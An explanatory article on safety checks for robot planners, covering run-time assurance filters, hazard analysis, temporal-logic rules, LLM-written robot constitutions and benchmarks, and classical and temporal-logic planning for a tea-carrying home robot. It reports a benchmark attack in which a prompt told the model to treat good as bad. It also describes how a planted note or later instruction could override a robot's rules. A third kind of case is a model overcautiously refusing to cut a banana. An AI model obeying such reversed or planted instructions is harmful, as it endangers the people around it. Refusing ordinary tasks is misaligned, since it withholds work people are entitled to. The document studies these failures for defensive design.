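# Robot planners with safety checks on their outputs, and the limits of verifying every action around people

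## The robot, the planner and the checks

A robot that works near people has to work out how to do what someone asked and avoid hurting anyone while doing it. Many designs use separate software for these two jobs. A planner turns a goal into a sequence of actions, using either an explicit model of the world or a language model. One or more checks then examine the planner's output and can block or change it before the motors move. Engineers have to write rules for the checks, prove what they can about them, decide what the robot does when a check blocks an action, and measure how often harmful actions still get through.

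Suppose a home robot with a wheeled base and a single arm has to carry a mug of hot tea from the kitchen to a person sitting in an armchair in the living room. A small child and a dog also live in the home, and either may come through the door at any moment.

### One errand through the stack

Engineers usually describe such a robot as a stack of layers, each of which passes its output to the next. Suppose someone asks it, "bring me my tea". Perception software takes in sound, camera images and depth readings, and identifies a mug, a counter, a doorway and a person in a chair. State estimation combines these detections with readings from the wheels and joints into a best guess of where the base is on the map of the home, what the gripper holds, who is in the room and how fast they are moving. The planner uses that estimate to produce steps such as driving to the kitchen, grasping the mug by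 its handle, driving to the armchair and putting the mug on the side table. Motion planning works out the paths for each step, such as a path for the base around the sofa and a path for the arm that keeps the mug upright. Control converts these paths into wheel speeds and joint torques, and adjusts them many times a second as the robot drifts off the path. The sensors then pick up the changed scene, and the cycle repeats.

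A plan check sits just after the planner and tests the proposed sequence, or only the next step, against written rules before it is passed on. One rule might forbid the robot to let go of a hot mug unless there is a flat surface under it, and the plan check can apply that rule while the robot is still in the kitchen. A motion filter sits lower, between control and the motors. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes this kind of filter as a mapping from the current state *x* and the controller's command *u*_des to the command *u*_act that reaches the motors. The two commands are usually the same. When the child runs in from the hall, the filter can slow the wheels within a fraction of a second, probably well before the planner has produced another route.

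A safety check works from the same state estimate as the planner unless the designers give it its own sensors. If the cameras miss a child behind the sofa, then the planner, the plan check and the motion filter all operate as if the room has no child in it. Interfaces between layers can also cause problems. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* that a mismatch in timing or representation between a high-level planner and a low-level controller can produce unsafe behaviour that neither would produce alone. For example, the plan check might approve putting an object on the side table a few seconds before the dog shoves the table aside. Some newer robots have fewer of these interfaces. A vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot motions, may never write out a plan for a plan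 check to review. A motion filter can still work with such a model because it needs only the state and the command.

### Why a separate check

Testing an answer is often much easier than finding one. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, uses sorting as an example. Suppose a programmer has a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify and a slow one that she has proved correct. She can still use the fast program if a small verified routine prevents it from adding, deleting or altering items and then checks the order of the output in one pass. If the output fails the check or arrives late, the slow program does the sorting. The combination sorts correctly whatever the fast program does, and Sha adds that this would still be true if a human replaced the fast program.

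Robots rarely allow such a clean test, because it may be impossible to tell from a single wheel command whether it is correct. Sha instead uses a weaker test of whether the machine, after carrying out the command, would still be in a state from which the simple controller can recover. The system rejects any command that might fail this test and allows the rest, even though nobody has shown them to be correct. For the tea robot, the test might be whether the base could still stop, without tipping the mug, before reaching any spot where the child could be by then. Checking this requires little more than a braking distance and an upper limit on the child's speed, and does not involve the tea, the armchairs or the choice of route.

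Hobbs and colleagues explain that a filter is generally simpler to verify than the controller above it, because the filter has no performance goals. The verification gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and engineers do not have to repeat it each time they change the controller. In their opening example, the controller is a human pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

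That system had to avoid only one hazard, the ground, which doesn't move. A living room has many hazards, and some of them move. Hobbs and colleagues also give two cautions that apply to any robot. They intend such filters to increase confidence in safety, not to replace the need for some confidence in the main controller. They also warn that a guarantee derived from a model of the machine becomes invalid when the real machine differs significantly from the model.

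### What "safe" can mean

Physical safety means keeping distance, speed, force and balance within limits. Sinha and colleagues define it formally as avoiding an unsafe subset of the physical states that the robot and its surroundings could be in. That subset includes states where an arm presses too hard on a person's hand. Semantic safety means avoiding harm that depends on what objects and situations mean. One of their examples is a robot that hands an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old. The same motion, with the same speed and grip, is harmless when the recipient is an adult, so limits on speed or force won't prevent this kind of harm.

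Sinha and colleagues treat the two as a spectrum. Towards the semantic end, the judgement depends more on context, and more time passes between the mistake and the injury. For example, the robot could set the tea down gently on a low table, staying within every force limit, and the child could reach up two minutes later and be scalded.

People who call an action safe may mean quite different things. They may mean only that it broke no rule in the specification, the written statement of what the robot must and must not do, in a form a program can check. They may mean that the action was acceptable to the people it affected. Or they may mean, usually without noticing, that it was the best action available. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others.

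A robot may keep every required distance but come up fast behind someone in an armchair, and that person may still want it out of the house. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, explains that a specification can never cover the full behaviour of a physical system in the world, so any guarantee holds only relative to the specification and its assumptions. It adds that people have to perceive a robot as safe before they will trust it, which may require a considerable extra margin. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish verification, which determines whether a system meets its requirements, from validation, which assesses whether it meets its user's needs. Conversely, a robot that enters the no-go zone around a child to steady a mug about to tip over her has broken a rule, but her parents are unlikely to object.

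Showing that an action is best requires ranking it against everything else the robot could have done. The *Communications* article gives the example of merging onto a highway, where the safest method is to wait until no other vehicle is near, which is unreasonable on a busy road. Similarly, the tea robot could stay in the kitchen until the child and the dog are asleep without breaking any rule, but the tea would be cold. As Hobbs and colleagues formulate it, a motion filter keeps *u*_act as close as possible to *u*_des while enforcing the constraints. It does not search for the best action, so if the planner has chosen a poor route, the filter passes on a similar one. The best available action may also be unacceptable, for example when the mug is already slipping from the gripper and even the least bad option would scald the dog.

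### Shakey, Simplex and the robots now leaving their cages

Planning robots have had some form of monitoring almost from the start. From 1966 to 1972 the Stanford Research Institute in California worked on a wheeled robot nicknamed Shakey, which moved among painted blocks and wedges. Nilsson (1984), in *Shakey the Robot*, describes a stack of five levels, with the vehicle at the bottom, a planner called STRIPS near the top and an executive program, PLANEX, above it. STRIPS searched for a sequence of actions, using a description of each action that listed its preconditions, the facts it would add to the robot's model of the world and the facts it would delete. Munson (1971), in *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment*, argued that a robot whose software cannot fully model its surroundings must be able to monitor whether its plan is succeeding. Fikes, Hart and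 Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, wanted three questions answered at every step: whether the plan so far had produced the expected results, which part had to come next, and whether that part could run in the present state of the world. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, describes how PLANEX did this by working backwards. It first tested whether the goal already held, then whether the facts needed for the last action held, then those needed for the last two, and so on. It ran the plan from the latest point that could still succeed, and if there was no such point it called STRIPS again. In a scenario that Fikes worked out on paper, the robot has to push three boxes together, discovers that two of them already touch, and skips that push. These checks tested whether the plan would still work, not whether it would hurt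 anybody. Shakey's closest equivalent to a motion filter was a set of touch sensors, the "cat-whiskers", which kept the vehicle from moving while any of them was in contact with something, although programs could override them.

The trusted backup controller came out of a fear of upgrading factory software. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) describe a plant that turned down a tested process improvement after an earlier change to the control code had halted production. Running several copies of the software and taking a majority vote does not solve the problem, because upgrading a minority of the copies has no effect and a bug in the majority brings down the system. Their Simplex architecture instead runs new software under the watch of a trusted safety controller, which can keep the plant out of states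 that cause damage or injury. To demonstrate it, they balanced an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over without constant correction, and invited the audience to put bugs into the control software while it was running. By their account, the bugs could not degrade the balancing. Crenshaw's doctoral thesis (2008) traces the general form of the idea to a 2001 paper by Sha, and describes it as combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Sha finds the same pattern in the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated main flight controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a secondary controller, based on the older 747's control laws, can handle. The 1995 report assumes that the controller can observe and control the state of the plant, which is true of a pendulum but not of a toddler.

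For decades, fences kept people away from robots and provided much of the protection that checks would now have to provide. A *Wall Street Journal* report that Mint carried in mid-2026 describes humanoid robots from the company Agility still working inside a Plexiglas cage at an auto-parts factory, while some makers plan to put humanoids into homes eventually. Some of these machines weigh close to 200 pounds, and a two-legged robot that loses power can fall on someone, so cutting the power is no longer an obviously safe response. An international standard on the problem is not due until mid-2028. Some planners now use language models, which can turn almost any spoken request into a list of steps, including requests for which no engineer wrote down preconditions and effects. Nobody knows how to prove such a model correct the way one can prove a simple sorting program correct. This makes a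 separate check more valuable but also harder to keep simple. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the guardrails on a robot with very broad abilities may themselves have to be "safety generalists", with an understanding of hazards as broad as the robot's range of tasks. Verifying such a guardrail could be about as hard as verifying the planner.

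## Writing down what the robot must not do

A program must be able to test each rule in the specification, so a rule cannot be as vague as "be careful with the tea". Engineers usually start with a hazard analysis, in which they list the harms they want to prevent and work out how the robot's own commands could cause them.

### From losses to constraints

Negri (2026), in *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, analyses a warehouse robot that carries inventory among people at up to 2 metres per second. Negri heads a robotics safety centre at Amazon Robotics and prepared the talk for an MIT workshop in March 2026. He used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that looks for control actions that would be unsafe in a particular situation. Such actions can occur when a part breaks, but also when every part works as designed.

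Negri's analysis begins with three losses: an injured or dead worker, damaged equipment, and lost working time. Negri traces each loss to hazards, such as the robot moving fast near a person, and turns each hazard into a constraint. The robot must stay farther from any human than its braking distance. It may go no faster than 1.0 metre per second within 2 metres of a person, and no faster than 0.5 metres per second within 1 metre. It must keep out of restricted zones and always be able to move in normal operation. A program can check most of these constraints directly against sensor readings.

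Negri then considers what would happen if each command the software can issue were missing, mistimed, too long or wrong for the situation, and identifies nine unsafe control actions. In one, the stop command never comes although a person is inside the braking distance. In another, it comes too late because the perception software is overloaded and takes 150 milliseconds. He also includes a stop that lasts too long with nobody nearby, because it wastes working time. The causes he gives are often ordinary. A passing robot blocks the laser scanner for 67 milliseconds while a worker steps into the gap, or staff wear yellow vests that were missing from the detector's training data. A slow change in the lighting lowers detection accuracy from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months without setting off an alarm.

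Negri derives eight requirements with pass marks from these causes. The robot must issue a stop within 100 milliseconds of detecting a person inside the braking distance, at least 95% of the time. The perception software must detect at least 98% of hazards across 50,000 scenarios, which would still allow a thousand misses. He counts his proposed design as meeting all eight requirements, but he had not yet scheduled the pilot with ten robots or the field trial with 120, so nobody had shown that real robots meet them.

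The same steps work for the tea robot. The loss is a scalded person, one hazard is an unsupported hot mug, and one unsafe control action is "open the gripper" while the mug is over somebody's lap. If the robot also cleans, a cloth that has mopped up raw chicken juice could carry bacteria to the child's tray, so "start wiping" is unsafe while the cloth is dirty.

### Three rules for the tea robot

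Most of these rules involve time, and engineers often write them in a temporal logic. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) explains the two kinds that roboticists use most. Linear temporal logic starts from statements that are either true or false at any moment, such as "the mug is hot". The set of true statements changes as the robot acts, and a rule either holds or fails for the resulting sequence of sets. The logic adds a few operators to the usual "and", "or" and "not", including G for "always", F for "eventually" and U for "until".

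The first rule for the tea robot is an invariant, a condition that must hold at every moment:

G (hot ∧ release ⇒ surface)

In words, whenever the mug is hot and the gripper is letting go, there must be a flat surface under it. Failing this even once breaks the rule. The order of the symbols matters. Tumova and colleagues use the example of an office robot that has to avoid an epoxy floor. G ¬epoxy requires the robot to stay off that floor at all times, but ¬G epoxy requires only that it be off the floor at some point.

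The second rule concerns order: do not reuse the cloth until it is clean. A natural first attempt is

¬reuse U clean

where "reuse" means that the robot starts a new wipe. Under the standard definition, this holds if the cloth becomes clean at some moment and the robot has not reused it at any moment before. That has two consequences the engineer probably didn't intend. A robot that throws the cloth away and never touches it again breaks the rule, because the cloth never becomes clean. And once someone has washed the cloth, the rule is satisfied for good, even if the cloth gets dirty again ten minutes later. A better version is

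G (soiled ⇒ ((¬reuse U clean) ∨ G ¬reuse))

which applies afresh each time the cloth gets dirty, and also allows the robot never to use it again.

The third rule has a number in it, so it needs signal temporal logic, which works on measured quantities in continuous time and lets the engineer set time limits. Suppose the robot must keep the hot mug at least 1 metre from the child for the next four seconds. If *d*(*t*) is the distance between them, the rule is

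G₍₀,₄₎ (*d*(*t*) − 1.0 ≥ 0)

where the subscript gives the start and end of the period in seconds. This logic also gives a margin, which Tumova and colleagues call robustness. For an "always" rule, the margin is the smallest value that the expression takes during the period. Say the distances at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds are 2.4, 1.9, 1.3, 1.2 and 1.7 metres. Subtracting 1.0 from each gives

margin = min(1.4, 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.7) = 0.2 metres

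So the robot kept the rule with 20 centimetres to spare. If the child had been 30 centimetres closer at the third second, the margin would have been −0.1 metres and the robot would have broken the rule.

A positive margin is only as reliable as the measurements behind it. If the cameras can misplace the child by 30 centimetres, a margin of 20 centimetres is weak evidence that the robot kept the required distance, and one reading per second may miss a closer approach between readings. When an engineer joins two rules with "and", the combined margin is the smaller of the two. Combining 0.2 metres of spare distance with 0.1 metres per second of spare speed would therefore give 0.1, which has no meaningful unit, so the engineer has to put the quantities on a common scale first.

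### Rules from experts, standards and pictures of accidents

Experts such as Negri can write rules by hand, and they know details, such as braking distances, that are hard to get elsewhere. But the work is slow, and they have to do it before the robot has seen the home. Tumova and colleagues also mention programs that accept structured English, and methods that learn a formula from examples of good and bad behaviour. More recently, people have tried using language models to help write the rules.

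One approach is to have the model translate an existing safety standard. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, prompted a language model to act as a safety expert and extract the key quantities from ISO 13849, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls. The result was a distance rule:

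*d* ≥ *v*_max × *T*_stop + 1.5 × *d*_brake

Here *v*_max is the highest speed at which robot and person can approach each other, *T*_stop is the delay between the camera capturing an image and the software's decision, and *d*_brake is the robot's braking distance. The language model translates the standard into a rule at the design stage, and ordinary code applies that rule while the robot runs. The plan checkers RoboGuard and SafeGate also use language models to produce formal rules. Huang and colleagues measured *T*_stop over 10,000 cycles in three scenes and found a worst case of about 58 milliseconds. They did not measure how often the model translates a standard correctly, and they leave engineers to verify its output.

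Huang and colleagues' formula multiplies the closing speed only by the signal delay, so it leaves out most of the distance a person can cover while the robot is braking. Suppose a robot and a person approach each other at 1 metre per second each, and the robot needs 0.3 metres to brake. The formula then requires a separation of 2 × 0.058 + 1.5 × 0.3, or about 0.57 metres. But if the robot brakes evenly, it takes 0.6 seconds to stop, and the person walks another 0.6 metres in that time. They would need to start about a metre apart to avoid contact. Huang and colleagues describe the padding as conservative, and it is if the person stands still, but it is too small in this example.

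In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) generated rules from images of things about to go wrong, rather than from a standard. They call the resulting list a robot constitution. It is written in ordinary language and goes at the start of a model's prompt. To produce the rules, they showed everyday scenes in homes and offices to a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, and had it propose a dangerous change, such as adding a small child next to the robot. An image generator made the change, and the vision-language model then wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with rules against the bad ones. One rule was never to point a running chainsaw at any living being. A language model then looked for a situation in which a rule would give the wrong result, amended the rule to cover it, and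 repeated this several times.

The same project produced the ASIMOV benchmark, a set of test questions based partly on these images and partly on injury reports from about 100 US emergency departments. Sermanet and colleagues used it to compare 339 constitutions, including Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, all with the model Gemini 1.5 Pro. They scored each constitution by how often the model agreed with human raters about whether an instruction was undesirable.

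The best constitution scored 84.3%, averaged over two conditions. In the normal condition it scored 87.7%, against 83.6% for the same model with no constitution. Even with the constitution, the model disagreed with people on roughly one instruction in eight. In the other condition, the prompt told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good while still obeying any constitution it had. There the constitution scored 80.9%, and the model without one scored 33.6%. Most of the benefit therefore came from the condition with the reversed prompt. That comparison is somewhat unfair because the model without a constitution had to judge whether an instruction was desirable, which is the notion the prompt reversed.

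Longer lists were not reliably better either. The winning constitution has almost 300,000 characters, too many for an owner to read. A two-rule constitution of 929 characters, based on what a good person would do, scored 88.8% in the normal condition, slightly more than the winner, but only 61.3% under attack. One generated list of 32 rules scored 79.1% in the normal condition, lower than the score with no rules.

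A model may recognise a danger and still fail to apply a rule about it. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ASIMOV-2.0, a second version of the benchmark, which contains 319 written scenarios, 287 videos and 164 images paired with a constraint. On the written scenarios, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 picked the most likely injury out of four options 92.3% of the time on average. For the images, each model received a physical limit of the robot, such as a payload of 10 kilograms per arm, and had to point at the objects the robot could handle. Depending on the model, between 38.6% and 75% of the answers pointed at something the constraint ruled out. The models did worst on limits of the gripper. Jindal and colleagues then trained a robotics model on just 200 further examples, and it broke fewer constraints than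 any of the others.

Developers have since replaced those models, so the error rates are probably out of date. Google DeepMind (2026) announced a newer version, ASIMOV-Agentic, in July 2026. According to the trade news site Forkast, it measures whether a model refuses unsafe tool calls and asks for human help when uncertain. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Google claims significant gains in following safety instructions for its own latest robotics model.

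### How meaning becomes a motion limit

A motion filter cannot use the word "hot" until somebody turns it into limits on positions, angles and speeds. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by Brunke and colleagues in which a filter constrained a robot arm differently when it carried a dry sponge than when it carried a cup of water. In a kitchen, the same approach blocked the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave or a spray can on a stove. For the tea robot, "this mug is full" might add a tilt limit of ten degrees and a region above the laptop that the mug may not enter, neither of which an empty mug would need.

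Brunke and colleagues worked with a robot arm. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system, CORE, for a robot that moves across a floor. CORE also works out the rules itself from camera images. A vision-language model lists safe and unsafe regions using four relations, which are on, near, around and between. It might list "on the floor" as safe and "around the wet-floor sign" as unsafe. A second model finds the pixels that belong to each object. For "around", the software widens the patch of pixels, and for "between" it fills in the gap, so that a row of traffic cones becomes a barrier.

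Next, the software uses depth readings to place these pixels on a grid of 20-centimetre squares. It counts the safe and unsafe readings in each square and treats the square as safe if at least half are safe. A square with 30 safe readings and 10 unsafe ones scores 0.75, so the robot may enter it. The motion filter then uses the distance from the robot to the edge of the safe area.

The simulation tests had 60 runs in a warehouse, a hospital and an outdoor residential area. In half, the controller was steering the robot somewhere it should not go, and in the other half its route was fine. CORE prevented the violation in 93.3% of the dangerous runs and let the robot carry on in 96.6% of the harmless ones. A version in which a language model wrote the rules before the robot saw the place prevented only 16.6% of the violations. A filter that only avoided obstacles prevented none, since a robot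 can drive between two cones without hitting anything.

Ravichandran and colleagues then ran 30 trials in a lab with Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. CORE succeeded in 26 of them (86.6%), failing in two of the 15 dangerous trials and two of the 15 harmless ones. In one harmless trial, the vision-language model produced a rule that was too cautious and blocked a safe route. The other three failures were grounding errors, in which the software misidentified something or put the boundary in the wrong place. Two of these errors allowed harmful movements in the dangerous trials. No trial failed because the filter let the robot cross a correctly placed boundary.

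The vision-language model also takes 4.1 seconds on average to produce its rules, and a robot moving at half a metre per second covers 2 metres in that time. In the simulations, some of the dangerous runs failed because the right rule arrived too late. The formal guarantee assumes that perception marks a region as unsafe before the robot enters it, which is reasonable for a traffic cone but much less so for a child who runs in from the hall. The researchers calculate that at least 90% of journeys will be safe, given that assumption and the detection rates they measured on 100 images from their own test sites. CORE's rules also apply only to regions of floor, so they can't express the rule about the cloth.

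### Who may set, change or lift a rule

A home robot receives rules and requests through the same microphone, but Tsai and colleagues argue that a homeowner's restriction, a guest's request, a warning label and a model's own inference should carry different authority. Suppose the owner has told the robot to stay out of the study, and a guest asks it to fetch a book from there. The robot should treat this as a task that the rule blocks, and leave the rule unchanged. If the owner then allows one trip into the study, that exception should not weaken any other rule.

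A warning label can reveal a hazard, and a model can identify a concern that nobody had thought of, but neither should be able to change the policy. Otherwise, a visitor could lift the owner's restriction by taping a note to the study door. Letting a model add restrictions is less risky than letting it remove them, because most mistakes in adding them would be false refusals. These can still do harm, for example if a no-go zone the model added keeps the robot from steadying a mug that is about to fall.

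Vision-language-action models generally do not make these distinctions, and Tsai and colleagues warn that putting a rule at the start of the prompt does not protect the rule from later instructions. They propose giving the model the rules separately from the task, with a record of who set each rule and who may change it. Software outside the model would control the changes. This is a position paper, and they have not yet built or tested the scheme.

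Even the owner's authority has limits. Tsai and colleagues note that a command can be authorised and still be physically unsafe, and that a robot told to carry a hot drink too fast should slow down or refuse. Someone else, perhaps the manufacturer, has to set rules the owner cannot override, because the drink might scald a visitor who never agreed to the risk.

Some rules should lapse when the facts change, without anyone's permission. The cloth rule ends when the cloth is clean, but the robot needs evidence of that. Tsai and colleagues want the robot to have a fresh observation of the same cloth, a valid confirmation or a trusted physical model before it lifts the restriction. If someone interrupts the robot while it is rinsing the cloth, its task record may read "cleaned" when the cloth is still dirty. Until it has checked the cloth, the robot should keep the restriction or take another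 cloth.

### How bad rules show themselves

A missing constraint is the hardest fault to spot, because the robot does harm without breaking any rule and the log shows no violation. Tsai and colleagues imagine a robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord is caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm keeps the required distance from the pitcher but still drags it off the table. Nobody can list every such relationship in advance, but engineers can test for particular ones. Tsai and colleagues suggest changing only the route of the cord while keeping the lamp, the pitcher and the request the same. If the robot's constraints don't change with the route, it has missed the cord.

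Software can find some conflicts between rules before the robot moves. For rules written in linear temporal logic, algorithms can generally determine whether any behaviour satisfies all of them at once. For signal temporal logic, generally no algorithm can always determine this. Even a perfect search covers only the situations in the model. Negri's warehouse robot must keep its distance from people and must always be able to move, and these constraints look compatible until three workers stand around it. Conflicts not found before deployment tend to appear as odd behaviour. Sermanet and colleagues recall an Asimov story in which a robot is ordered to collect fuel from a place that is dangerous to it, and runs in circles around the fuel because two of its laws conflict.

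Rules also go wrong when the facts behind them are stale. The cloth wrongly recorded as clean is one example, and CORE's grid could have a similar problem. If the counts for each square only grow, a square with 50 safe readings needs more than 50 unsafe ones before the robot treats it as dangerous, even if someone has just put a wet-floor sign there. Tsai and colleagues propose testing for this by showing the robot identical scenes with different histories. In one, the robot has verified that the cloth is clean. In another, someone interrupted the cleaning, and in a third, there is only a record that the cleaning took place.

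Rules that are too broad make a model refuse ordinary tasks. When Sermanet and colleagues tried a constitution on live video, the model rejected cutting a banana because it classified the banana as fragile. It also rejected cutting an egg, under a rule against harming living things, though the researchers regard that as a moral question on which people disagree. Whether a rule is useful also depends on where the robot works. A rule that robots must freeze whenever a person is around may suit a factory, but a hospital robot following it would hardly ever move. Tests made up only of dangerous tasks cannot reveal that a rule is too broad. A filter that blocked every movement by Spot would have scored 15 out of 15 on CORE's dangerous trials and zero on the harmless ones.

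## Planning with explicit reasoning, and what to leave to the checks

Once engineers have written the rules, they have to decide whether the planner should account for each one as it plans or leave a check to catch any violation. The better choice depends partly on how the planner works and on what anyone can prove about its plans.

### The tea errand as a search problem

In classical planning, a state is a list of the facts true at one moment. As in Shakey's planner, STRIPS, each action has preconditions, which must be true before the robot can take it, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. An action may also have a cost. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a given starting state to a given goal.

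Most classical planners now read the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Users conventionally write two files, as *A complementary study on PlanGPT* (2026) explains. The domain file defines the types of object, the kinds of fact and the actions. The problem file lists the actual objects, the starting state and the goal.

Suppose the tea robot is in the living room with an empty gripper. The mug is on the kitchen counter, and a book lies on the side table where the tea should go. The robot can reach the kitchen through the hall, which is 7 metres, or through the dining room, which is 10. Five actions are enough:

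```
(:action clear-table
  :precondition (and (at living-room) (gripper-empty))
  :effect (and (table-clear) (increase (total-cost) 1)))

(:action drive
  :parameters (?from ?to ?route)
  :precondition (and (at ?from) (gripper-empty)
                     (joins ?route ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (at ?to) (not (at ?from))
               (increase (total-cost) (length ?route))))

(:action grasp-mug
  :precondition (and (at kitchen) (gripper-empty) (mug-on counter))
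  :effect (and (holding mug) (not (gripper-empty))
               (not (mug-on counter)) (increase (total-cost) 1)))

(:action carry-mug
  :parameters (?from ?to ?route)
  :precondition (and (at ?from) (holding mug)
                     (joins ?route ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (at ?to) (not (at ?from))
               (increase (total-cost) (length ?route))))

(:action put-mug
  :precondition (and (at living-room) (holding mug) (table-clear))
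  :effect (and (mug-on table) (gripper-empty) (not (holding mug))
               (not (table-clear)) (increase (total-cost) 1)))
```

The goal is `(mug-on table)`. Each metre of driving costs 1, and so does each use of the arm.

At the start, the robot can clear the table or drive to the kitchen by either route. The planner works out the state that each of these would produce, then the actions possible from there, and so on. One branch of this search goes straight to the kitchen, grasps the mug and carries it back. It then gets stuck, because the book is still on the table and the robot has no free gripper to move it. A person would put the mug on the floor for a moment, but the model has no such action. The planner drops that branch and finds this plan:

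1. clear-table (cost 1)
2. drive to the kitchen through the hall (7)
3. grasp-mug (1)
4. carry-mug to the living room through the hall (7)
5. put-mug (1)

The total is 17, and no plan in this model costs less.

Suppose the child is playing on the hall floor. The engineer adds 6 to the cost of carrying the hot mug through the hall, so that step now costs 13, compared with 10 through the dining room. The old plan would now cost 23. In the lowest-cost plan, which totals 20, the robot drives to the kitchen through the hall and carries the tea back through the dining room. It still passes the child on the way to the kitchen, but with an empty gripper.

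If the penalty were only 2, the hall route would have a total cost of 9, and the robot would carry the tea past the child. It would do the same with the penalty of 6 if the dining-room route were 14 metres long. A penalty lets the planner trade the child's safety against distance. An engineer who never wants that trade can add "the child is not on this route" to the preconditions of `carry-mug`. Then, if somebody has shut the dining-room door, the planner will report that it has no plan.

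### What the planner guarantees

A sound planner returns only valid plans, in which every action's preconditions hold when the action starts and the goal holds at the end. An optimal planner returns a valid plan with the lowest possible cost. A common method is A\* search, which repeatedly extends the partial plan with the lowest sum of the cost so far and the estimated remaining cost. If the estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost, the first complete plan that A\* selects has the lowest possible cost. For the tea errand, the estimate could be the shortest distance the robot still has to drive. *A complementary study on PlanGPT* used the planner Fast Downward with both A\* and a greedy strategy. Greedy search often finishes sooner but may return a plan with a higher cost than necessary.

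Both guarantees hold only in the model. If the child leaves the hall and sits down in the dining room just after the robot has made its plan, the plan is still valid and optimal in the model, but the robot following it will carry a mug of hot tea right past her. Classical planning assumes that the starting state is correct, that each action has exactly its listed effects and that nothing else changes. Which plan is optimal also depends on the engineer's choice of 6 as the penalty for passing a child, and no proof can justify that choice.

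### From symbols to arm movements

The preconditions of `put-mug` don't include the position of the lamp on the side table, and the arm may be unable to reach the clear part of the table without knocking the lamp over. Task and motion planning combines the search over symbolic actions with geometric tests of each one. For `put-mug`, the software looks for a place where the base can stand, an arm pose that rests the mug on the table, and a path to that pose that touches nothing else. If it can't find all three, it can add a fact such as "the lamp blocks the table from the left" to the symbolic model and search again. In the next plan, the robot might approach from the other side of the armchair or move the lamp first.

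A choice that looks harmless at one step can make a later step impossible. Gripping the mug by the rim from above is easy at an open counter, but the gripper may not fit under the lampshade. If so, the software has to go back and try gripping the handle.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, describe what can happen when the symbolic planner and the motion planner exchange too little information. If the symbolic model reduces a cluttered shelf to the single fact "reachable", the symbolic planner may keep proposing sequences that the motion planner rejects, and the robot can replan endlessly without moving.

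When task and motion planning succeeds, it shows that every step has a collision-free path in the geometric model. Relying on that result assumes that the cameras measured the shapes and positions correctly and that nothing moves before the arm gets there. When planning fails, a usable path may still exist. Many motion planners build paths from randomly sampled positions, and Tumova and colleagues explain that some of these methods are only "probabilistically complete", meaning that if a path exists, the chance of finding it approaches certainty as the number of samples grows. A search that stops after two seconds may therefore miss a narrow but usable path past a lamp, and the planner may discard a good plan.

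### Building a controller from a temporal logic rule

A classical goal describes the final state, while a rule such as the one about the dirty cloth restricts the whole sequence of actions. Temporal-logic synthesis generates such a sequence, or a controller, directly from the rule. Tumova and colleagues set out four steps for a robot model with a finite number of states and predictable actions.

First, an algorithm turns the formula into a Büchi automaton, a state machine that accepts exactly the sequences that satisfy the formula. The cloth rule needs only two states. The automaton enters the restricted state when the cloth gets dirty and leaves it when the cloth is clean. While restricted, it has no transition for reusing the cloth. The algorithm then combines the automaton with the robot model, so that each combined state records both the robot's situation and whether the restriction applies.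 A robot model with 100 states would give at most 200 combined states. The algorithm searches this graph for a "lasso", a path that leads into a loop containing an accepting state. The robot's actions along the lasso form the plan, such as wiping the table, washing the cloth and then repeating a daily cleaning round indefinitely.

If the search finds a lasso, those actions satisfy the formula in the model. If it finds none, no sequence of actions can satisfy the formula, so the search also reveals conflicts between rules. The search can require a lot of computation because the automaton can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, although Tumova and colleagues report that the automaton is usually much smaller in practice. Engineers can also assign weights to the actions, for example to minimise the longest gap between visits to the charging station.

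Because the child is unpredictable, synthesis can model the situation as a game in which she is the opponent. The algorithm looks for a strategy that satisfies the formula for everything the model allows her to do. For some formulas, this requires an automaton whose size can be doubly exponential in the formula's length.

A cheaper option restricts the formulas to a simpler class and writes the problem as

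φ_e ⇒ φ_g

where φ_e states the assumptions about the surroundings and φ_g states what the robot must achieve. For the tea robot, φ_e might include "the child never stays in the doorway forever". The arrow has an awkward consequence. If an assumption turns out to be false, the whole formula is true whatever the robot does, so the proof no longer says anything about φ_g. Engineers should therefore avoid relying on an assumption about the child for a rule that protects her.

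It can also be hard to decide how much disturbance to assume. Tumova and colleagues give the example of an underwater vehicle in a current. If engineers assume too strong a current, no plan may exist, and if they assume too weak a one, the vehicle may be lost. Two of them therefore worked on calculating the largest disturbance under which the vehicle could still meet its specification, along with a controller that meets it under that disturbance. Operators can then compare that figure with sea conditions before launch. A similar figure for a home robot might be the highest speed of an approaching child that it could handle.

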